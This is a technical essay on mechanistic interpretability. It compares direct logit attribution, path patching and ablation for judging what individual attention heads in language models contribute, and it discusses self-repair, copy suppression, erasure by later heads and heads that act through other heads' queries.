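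This is good evidence that the roles don't depend on one particular rule. But only the rule changed; the prompts still contained four pairs of digits, and the answer was still "A" or "B". A head that lowers whichever label it attends to most could keep its role in this test without responding to the rule itself.

### From labels to words

Wang made a larger change by replacing the digits with words. The new tasks used 60 pairs of opposites and 50 pairs of countries and their capitals, with four completed examples before each question. Removing the writer heads from Pythia-410M lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.33 to 0.59 nats on both tasks, regardless of which rule family was used to find those heads.

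The cancellers behaved less consistently. Removing the six found on the hierarchical rules raised the correct logit by 0.14 nats on capitals but lowered it by 1.56 nats on antonyms, so together these heads support the answer on antonyms. That drop is more than three times the effect of removing the writers found on the same rules.

The three cancellers found on the modular rules are all among these six. If the effects of removing heads add up, as they nearly did for writers and cancellers, we can subtract to estimate what the other three contribute:

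| Tested on | All six removed | Three found on both families | Other three, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical rules | +0.29 | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| Modular rules | +0.33 | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Antonyms | −1.56 | +0.03 | −1.59 |
| Capitals | +0.14 | +0.23 | −0.09 |

The three heads found on both families show no reversal as a group, though their effect on antonyms is close to zero. Almost all of the reversal comes from the other three heads or from an interaction between the two sets. Testing the six heads one at a time would show whether a single head is responsible.

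Wang tested only one head individually, 11.4. Removing it lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.069 nats on antonyms (95% confidence interval 0.028 to 0.109) and had no clear effect on capitals. The head's effect therefore changed sign on antonyms, as the group's did, but was less than a twentieth as large.

### Does the head suppress what the examples demonstrated?

Wang suggests that head 11.4 follows a simple principle, "suppress what was demonstrated". On the rule tasks, the correct label usually appears in the examples, so suppressing demonstrated labels can make the correct one less likely. On antonyms, the answer is usually a new word, so after examples such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", suppressing "cold" and "small" would remove wrong candidates and make the right word more likely.

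The earlier version says that copy suppression predicts the reversal on antonyms "when the demonstrated label is the answer". This seems backwards, because if the answer had appeared in the examples, suppressing it would make the head a canceller.

Even with that corrected, the explanation doesn't fit the results well. Lowering the logits of "cold" and "small" raises the probability of the correct word but doesn't directly change that word's own logit, which is what Wang measured. The explanation would need some further effect through later layers or the normalisation scale. It also doesn't fit the results on capitals. The answer there is usually a new word too, so the principle predicts the same sign as on antonyms, but head 11.4 had no clear effect and the six cancellers together still opposed the answer.

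The readout also changed along with the task. On the rule tasks, Wang measured the correct label's logit relative to the other label's. On the word tasks, the readout was the correct word's logit alone. If removing the six heads lowered every word's logit by 1.56, this readout would fall by 1.56 while the model's probabilities stayed the same. Since the word-task experiments measured total effects, they also don't show that any head's direct effect changed sign.

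A better test would keep one readout, such as the correct antonym against a fixed wrong word, and change only whether the correct antonym appears among the examples. If the head suppresses demonstrated answers, it should push down the correct antonym only when the examples include that word.

### Changing only the instruction

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, changed the task while keeping the facts in the prompt and the possible answer tokens the same. Each prompt lists which arrows are present between three points, A, B and C. In the instruction, they ask either whether there is a path from A through B to C or whether there is an arrow directly from A to C.

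Researchers slightly changed the output of a chosen head in each of five models and measured the effect on later parts of the model. In all five, the pattern of influence changed with the instruction. In the smallest, Falcon-H1-1.5B, the first head's influence on the third more than doubled when the instruction changed from the path to the direct arrow, while its influence on the later residual stream fell by about a fifth.

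In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they also kept the written instruction the same and added a fixed vector to the residual stream in an early layer. This made the models answer about a different arrow, and the same later heads began to respond to it. The weights hadn't changed, so the difference came from the input to the heads. These experiments show how a head with fixed weights can start to write something different when the task changes, but they don't show writers becoming cancellers, because they didn't measure direct effects on the answer.

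### A suppressing head without a target

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the Mary and John task with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium. A Colored Objects prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. Among the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 were the same.

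Head 19.1 shows that a head can keep its function while its importance changes. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, it attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. Merullo and colleagues call it a negative mover head, but in their path patching it supports the correct answer more than any other head does, so it is a writer by the definition used here. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small also lower the logit of the name they attend to, but that name is "Mary", so they are cancellers.

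On Colored Objects, head 19.1 accounts for only about 1% of the logit difference. It puts most of its attention on the first token and typically less than 5% on the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced the head to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours, the model's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 78.1%. The head could still lower the logit of whatever it attended to, but normally it wasn't attending to the wrong answers. The researchers had to know the right answer to direct the head's attention, so the result doesn't show that the model could have corrected itself.

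Three other heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name, help on the Mary and John task but slightly hurt on Colored Objects, where replacing their outputs improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. On Colored Objects, they spread their attention over all the colours instead of focusing on the wrong ones. They act through later heads, so the effect that reverses is indirect and doesn't make them cancellers.

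The overlap may be smaller in larger models. In a preliminary comparison of the ten most important heads for each task, the two tasks shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of XL's ten heads for the Mary and John task also copied words on Colored Objects, and a fifth suppressed words on both tasks. A head can therefore do the same thing on two tasks but be important on only one.

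### When suppression gives the right answer

In some tasks, such as Sudoku, a repeated item is always wrong, because each digit may appear only once in every row, column and three-by-three box. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a small transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles. Apart from a few special markers, each token in the model's vocabulary represents one digit in one cell.

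Kniazev and Fijalkow used direct logit attribution to find what individual heads write. Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to particular rows, columns or boxes. These heads lower the logits of digits already present there and raise those of missing digits. To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of three such heads with averages. The logits of illegal placements in the area each head attends to rose by 0.94 to 1.69, while those in a comparable area elsewhere fell slightly.

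Head 10.7 also lowers items that have already appeared, but on the Mary and John task this works against the correct name. In Sudoku, the same behavior removes moves that can't be right. If the readout is the correct placement minus an illegal one, these heads should count as writers. If the alternative is another legal digit for the same cell, they may have almost no effect, because they raise both.

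The sign of a head's effect therefore depends on the task and the readout as well as the head. Head 11.4 is a canceller on Wang's two rule families when the readout compares the correct label with the other label, but its results on antonyms and capitals don't support calling it a canceller more generally.

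## When does a direct effect misstate how much the model needs a head?

The three name movers in GPT-2 small have the largest positive direct effects on the Mary and John task. But when Kevin Wang et al. replaced the outputs of all three with averages at the same time, the logit difference, usually 3.56 nats, fell by only about 0.18 nats, or 5%.

They then ran path patching on the altered model and found that other heads now supplied "Mary". They named the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the knockout "backup name movers". Before the knockout, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two copied the repeated name, "John", which is the wrong answer. Seeing a head copy "John" in the intact model gives no reason to expect it to help with "Mary" after a knockout.

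Heads 10.7 and 11.10 probably contribute to the recovery too. McDougall and colleagues showed that these heads attend to "Mary" because the name movers predict it, so they should suppress "Mary" less once the name movers are gone.

How much the model needs a head therefore depends on which other heads are present. To avoid dismissing heads that have a substitute, Kevin Wang et al. tested each of the 26 heads in their circuit after removing some of the others, usually those with the same role. Every head then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

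### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of recovery self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied it in 2023 under the name "Hydra effect". They removed whole layers while a model completed statements from CounterFact, a dataset of facts, and found no clear correlation between a layer's direct effect and the change in the logits after its removal.

A whole layer is a lot to remove, and facts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed one head at a time and used a broad sample of the text on which the models had trained, a million tokens for most of them. They recorded each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, let the later layers respond, and calculated

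self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit. Its output on unrelated text adds roughly nothing, so replacing the original output with that one removes a direct contribution of about 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

The same formula applies to a head that lowers the correct logit, but the repair is negative. If the head's direct effect is −0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, the repair is −0.3. The direct effect of such a head can therefore overstate how much removing it would raise the logit.

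Rushing and Nanda tested seven models, the largest being Llama-7B. For each head, they averaged the results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but the repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still had a small but noticeable effect. In early layers, removing a head often did more damage than its direct effect suggested, because later components depended on its output.

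The amount of self-repair varies widely around these averages. In Pythia-410M, it differed from token to token even for a single head. It was sometimes larger than the direct effect, so removing a head that directly supported the correct token raised that token's logit. Head 20.14 had large direct effects on some tokens, but these did not clearly correlate with the effects of removing it. We therefore can't correct for self-repair by reducing every direct effect by the same percentage.

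### One head, three measurements

The following example uses invented numbers. Head A raises the correct answer's logit. A later head can partly make up for the loss if A is removed, and a later MLP partly cancels what A writes. Removing A also shrinks the final residual stream, so normalisation scales up everything that remains by 10%.

| Contribution to the readout | With head A | Without head A | Change |
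|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Later head that takes over | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Later MLP that opposes A | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Everything else | +2.3 | +2.3 | 0 |
| Enlargement by normalisation | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| **Readout** | **3.0** | **2.75** | **−0.25** |

Direct logit attribution gives A a score of +1.0. The model loses only 0.25 nats without A, so the total effect is +0.25 and the repair is 0.75. A's indirect effect, as defined in the first section, is −0.75.

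Path patching gives a third number. In the version by Kevin Wang et al., the later head stays at +0.1 while the MLP and the normalisation respond. If the enlargement is still 10%, the readout falls to (2.3 + 0.1 − 0.2) × 1.1 = 2.42, so A's direct effect is +0.58. All three numbers are valid, because each is measured with different parts of the model held fixed.

### What causes the repair?

Some repair comes from normalisation alone. In Pythia-160M, no attention head or MLP can read the output of a last-layer head, yet removing such a head still produced self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measured the scale of the final stream before and after removing head 11.2, again on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and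 on all of them when they replaced it with zero.

They suggest that the scale shrinks because a head with a large direct effect usually writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing its output shortens the stream. As with the fixed-scale error in direct logit attribution, this change in scale should affect the difference between two names' logits less than it affects a single token's logit.

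In their summary, Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation. But they calculated this figure by dividing the repair from normalisation by the head's direct effect, not by the total repair. In the example above, normalisation accounts for 0.25, which is 25% of the direct effect but a third of the repair. They also set negative percentages to 0 and percentages above 100 to 100 before averaging, because the ratios were otherwise too extreme to interpret. They treat the figure as a sign that normalisation matters, not as a precise estimate.

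Repair can also occur when a later component that normally opposes the head writes less once the head is gone. Rushing and Nanda call this "anti-erasure" and trace part of it to individual MLP neurons. After removing head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, they identified, for each token, the neuron in the last MLP layer that contributed most to the repair. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct logit and lowered it less after the removal, even though the layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit.

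A few neurons can account for a large share of this. In Llama-7B, the top neuron in the last MLP layer made up at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in more than 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. The important neurons differ between prompts. For head 10.11, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in both directions, so a few neurons don't explain all of it.

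It is less clear why models recover at all. Kevin Wang et al. suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that the stream holds a provisional prediction and each layer reduces its remaining error. On this account, several heads may be able to supply "Mary", but a later head does so only if no earlier one has. Repair through normalisation follows from the arithmetic, so it needs neither explanation.

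Some repair may also be a by-product of the unnatural states that ablation creates. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend avoiding zero ablation, keeping the normalisation scale fixed, or using path patching. They also note that partial repair seldom hides the most important heads, because a few components have far larger effects than the rest. Heads whose effects are close to the cut-off for importance are more likely to be misclassified.

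### When later heads erase an earlier head's output

Even when nobody removes any part of the model, a head's output may not remain in the residual stream until the end. Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components clear information out of the stream to make room, because it has far fewer dimensions than the components that write to it have combined.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. To track how much of a head's output remains in the stream, they used the projection ratio:

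projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b)

Here b is the head's output and a is the vector compared with it. Suppose the head writes b = (2, 0) and the stream is a = (2, 1). The ratio is 4/4 = 1, so the output is fully present. If a later head writes (−1.8, 0.5), which has a ratio of −0.9, the stream becomes (0.2, 1.5). Its ratio is now 0.1, so only a tenth of the first head's output is left.

On 300 samples of training text, the output of head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2) remained almost fully present until the attention heads in layer 2 removed most of it. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction. Their combined projection ratio had a median of −0.907, meaning they erased 90.7% of L0H2's output at the median. In a quarter of the measurements, the ratio was below −1.128, so they removed more than L0H2 had written.

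A negative ratio doesn't prove that the six heads respond to L0H2, because they might write in that direction anyway. Janiak and colleagues tested this by subtracting L0H2's output from the stream that these heads use to compute their values. The rest of the model, including the heads' attention weights, still received the normal stream. After the attention heads in layer 2, 91% of L0H2's output remained, compared with 12% in an ordinary run. The six heads therefore erase the output because they read it. Some of it still disappeared in later layers, so other components also erase it.

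### Why both scores mislead

Direct logit attribution counts what L0H2 wrote and what the six heads wrote as separate terms. Janiak and colleagues compared these terms at every position in 30 text samples, using the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens. For the six heads, they counted only the part of the output that came from reading L0H2. The two scores had a correlation of −0.70, and each additional nat from L0H2 came with about −0.61 nats from the six heads.

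They also wrote prompts to show how this can mislead. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model gives "bottom" a log probability 1.07 nats higher than "top". L0H2 has a clearly positive score, which suggests that it contributed to this answer. But its score stayed the same when they gave it the input from each of 300 random, unrelated texts, whereas the scores of other high-scoring heads changed a great deal.

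Suppose L0H2 scores +1.0 for "bottom" and the six heads together score −0.9 in response. Sorting by sign would show one strong writer and several cancellers, although their combined contribution is only +0.1. L0H2 isn't responding to the cupboard, and the six heads score negatively because they erase L0H2's output, not because they carry evidence against "bottom". Both scores are correct as terms in the sum, but neither describes how the model chose the word. Removing L0H2 would also remove most of the −0.9, so what is erasure in the intact model would look like self-repair in an ablation.

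Janiak and colleagues deliberately looked for misleading cases by choosing words whose unembedding vectors point the same way as L0H2's output. They studied one head in one small model, so their results don't show how common the problem is. They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking attribution against activation patching. Path patching would also help, because constant outputs don't affect its results.

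### Are cancellers erasers?

The cancellers Han-yu Wang found are unlikely to be artefacts of exactly this kind, because Wang's scores exclude constant outputs. But a canceller could still erase an earlier output that changes from prompt to prompt.

If a head cancels an earlier component's output, its negative effect should shrink when that component is removed. But head 11.4's score hardly changed when Han-yu Wang removed the strongest earlier contributor. Head 11.4 could still be cancelling the output of an MLP or of several weaker heads.

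The group ablations support the same conclusion, since the cancellers kept most of their effect when the writers were removed. Some writers are also in later layers than the last canceller, so the cancellers can't be erasing what those writers add.

Han-yu Wang reports stronger connections from writers to later cancellers than between random pairs of heads in all six settings, which is some evidence of a link between the two groups. The stronger connections could mean that cancellers respond to writers, but they don't show that this response accounts for much of the cancellers' opposition. The first version lists erasure of this kind among the explanations it rules out for all 27 canceller assignments. The tests described here support ruling this out for the writers' output, but not for everything else a canceller might erase.

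Copy suppression in GPT-2 small resembles erasure more closely, because head 10.7 counteracts a prediction that earlier heads have made. But the earlier prediction affects head 10.7 through its query, whereas the six heads in GELU-4L read L0H2's output through their values and write its negative.

### Heads that act through another head's query

A direct effect can also understate how much the model needs a head. The S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) are essential to the Mary and John task, but they work through the name movers instead of writing "Mary" into the stream themselves. On average, they put 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Their output changes the name movers' queries, so that the name movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

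Kevin Wang et al. found these heads by path patching into the name movers' inputs. They concentrated on the queries because the name movers' values seemed to do little more than copy the name at each position, and because the key for "Mary" is unlikely to contain much information about the task, as "Mary" appears before either name is repeated.

A small example shows how a head with no direct effect can determine the answer. Suppose a name mover would add 3 nats to the readout if it attended only to "Mary" and subtract 3 if it attended only to "John". An S-Inhibition head changes its attention from 50% on each name to 90% on "Mary" and 10% on "John":

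without the S-Inhibition head: 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 0

with the S-Inhibition head: 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4

If the S-Inhibition head writes nothing along the answer direction, its attribution score is zero, even though the model loses 2.4 nats without it. The name mover's score is the full 2.4 nats, although that head couldn't have distinguished between the names by itself.

A direct effect also misses the influence of the heads that first detect the repeated name, because they act at the second "John" and all of their influence is indirect. Kevin Wang et al. replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences where the first "John" was in a different position. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they did the same to the S-Inhibition heads.

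### Late heads with no direct score

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found that attribution can overstate or understate how much the model needs a late head, even though late heads have fewer components after them, which might make attribution more reliable. They studied calculations in which a model gets the plus or minus sign wrong but the rest of the arithmetic right. Their readout was the logit of the sign the model wrote minus that of the other sign, so a head that raises it on these prompts supports the mistake.

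In Gemma-3-27B, heads 60.4 and 60.5 had attribution scores of about zero. Agarwal and colleagues set each head's output to zero on 73 new errors in integration by parts. Removing head 60.5 lowered the wrong sign's lead over the correct one by 0.45 nats, and removing 60.4 raised it by 0.51. Neither removal changed the chosen sign on any prompt. When they simultaneously removed all the heads that supported the wrong sign, the lead fell by 0.80 nats and the model switched to the correct sign in 5 of the 73 cases.

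They conclude that these heads act through later MLPs, which fits a zero direct effect and a non-zero total effect. But the zero direct effects need checking. Gemma 2 normalises each attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. If Gemma 3 does too, leaving this step out of the direct-effect calculation could shrink the scores of heads that do write along the answer direction.

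A direct effect can also overstate how much the model needs a head, as it does for head 36.33 in Phi-4. Its attribution score was the highest of any head or MLP layer in that model, at +2.89 nats on determinants and +3.99 on integration by parts. Removing it lowered the wrong sign's lead by only 0.46 and 0.23 nats, and both effects vanished when Agarwal and colleagues repeated the experiment.

Phi-4 also has much more support for the wrong sign than it needs to produce it. On determinants, the sign's median lead was 17.8 nats, with support from about fifteen late MLP layers. Replacing the outputs of the fifteen highest-scoring MLP layers with averages lowered the lead by only 1.34 nats. The highest-scoring layers here write the sign, but removing them would not change it.

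Agarwal and colleagues interpret some of their other results as self-repair, but simple addition might explain them. In Qwen-2.5-72B, they removed the part of each late MLP layer's output that lies along the direction separating the two signs. Removing it from five layers together lowered the wrong sign's lead on determinants by 2.52 nats, while removing it from any single layer lowered the lead by at most 0.46. Five separate effects of up to 0.46 can add up to 2.3, so the large joint effect shows that several layers contribute to the lead, but not that one compensates for another. Evidence of compensation would be a joint effect clearly larger than the sum of the separate effects.

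### Can large contributions be unnecessary?

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* asks whether every head with a large contribution to the answer's logit matters equally. Its prompts hide one relevant sentence in a long text and ask a question whose answer the model has to infer from that sentence. The method splits a head's attribution score by position and calculates

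score = contribution from the relevant sentence − contribution from an equally long stretch of other text

The second term is an average over the rest of the text. The heads with the highest scores matter. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the queries of the top five heads with averages lowered a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0.321, and replacing those of the top 50 lowered it to zero. Replacing the queries of random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402.

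The researchers then did this to the heads with the most negative scores, and performance stayed close to normal. They say these heads make large contributions, but mainly from irrelevant positions, and conclude that a head can contribute a lot to the answer without being necessary.

That conclusion is plausible, but the scores could have another explanation. Suppose the relevant sentence has 20 tokens and the rest of the text has 2,000. A head that adds 2 to the answer's logit from irrelevant positions, and nothing from the sentence, scores 0 − 2 × 20/2,000 = −0.02. A head that only subtracts 0.5 through the relevant sentence scores −0.5. The most negative scores may therefore belong mainly to heads that lower the answer's logit, and we wouldn't expect the model to need those heads to answer correctly.

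The ablation also leaves part of each head working, because replacing the query changes where a head attends but not its values or output matrix. If a head's output includes a similar contribution from many irrelevant positions, an average query might preserve most of it. To test whether the model depends on that contribution, the researchers would have to remove the head's output itself.

The same paper reports a more direct disagreement between the two kinds of measurement. When the researchers ranked heads by activation patching instead, the two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, though both methods mostly selected late heads. The researchers therefore treat the high-scoring heads as important as a group rather than individually.

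### When attribution is more informative

When some heads raise an answer's logit and others lower it, removing one head can hide its effect. If a backup head compensates, the readout hardly changes, even though the removed head supplied the answer in the original run. Attribution still shows whether the head raised or lowered the logit.

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, used attribution to study this kind of competition. Their prompts contain several examples of one arithmetic operation, such as addition, and one example of a different operation. The model has to apply the operation most examples show. They measured how much more each head supported the correct rule than the wrong one, with and without the bad example. The heads whose support for the correct rule fell most when the bad example was added, which they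 called "susceptible heads", were mostly in late layers.

A susceptible head isn't necessarily a canceller. If a bad example lowers the head's preference for the correct rule from +0.8 to +0.3, the head is still a writer. Ablating the head on the prompt with the bad example would measure what the model loses without it, but not how much the example had weakened the head's support.

Jiao and colleagues also ran ablations, because they don't accept attribution alone as evidence of causal influence. Removing five susceptible heads from Qwen3-0.6B improved its performance on prompts with a bad example by a relative 10.3%, while removing five random heads lowered it by 0.9%. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing five susceptible heads improved performance by only 0.9% (± 1.5). Attribution therefore helped find candidate heads but didn't predict how much removing them would help.

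It also only partly showed where the error starts. Jiao and colleagues separately identified heads, mostly in early and middle layers, that attend strongly to one example and change their output a lot when that example is wrong. Removing these heads made the late susceptible heads less sensitive to the wrong example, so the early heads can influence the outcome through late heads without directly supporting either rule.

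Which measurement to use depends on the question:

| Question | Measurement | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What does the head write for or against the answer on this prompt? | Direct logit attribution | Later components may erase it |
| How does its direct effect change between two prompts? | Path patching to the output | Contributions common to both prompts disappear |
| What does the intact model lose without it? | Ablation, with all later layers free to respond | Backup heads and normalisation may make up the loss |
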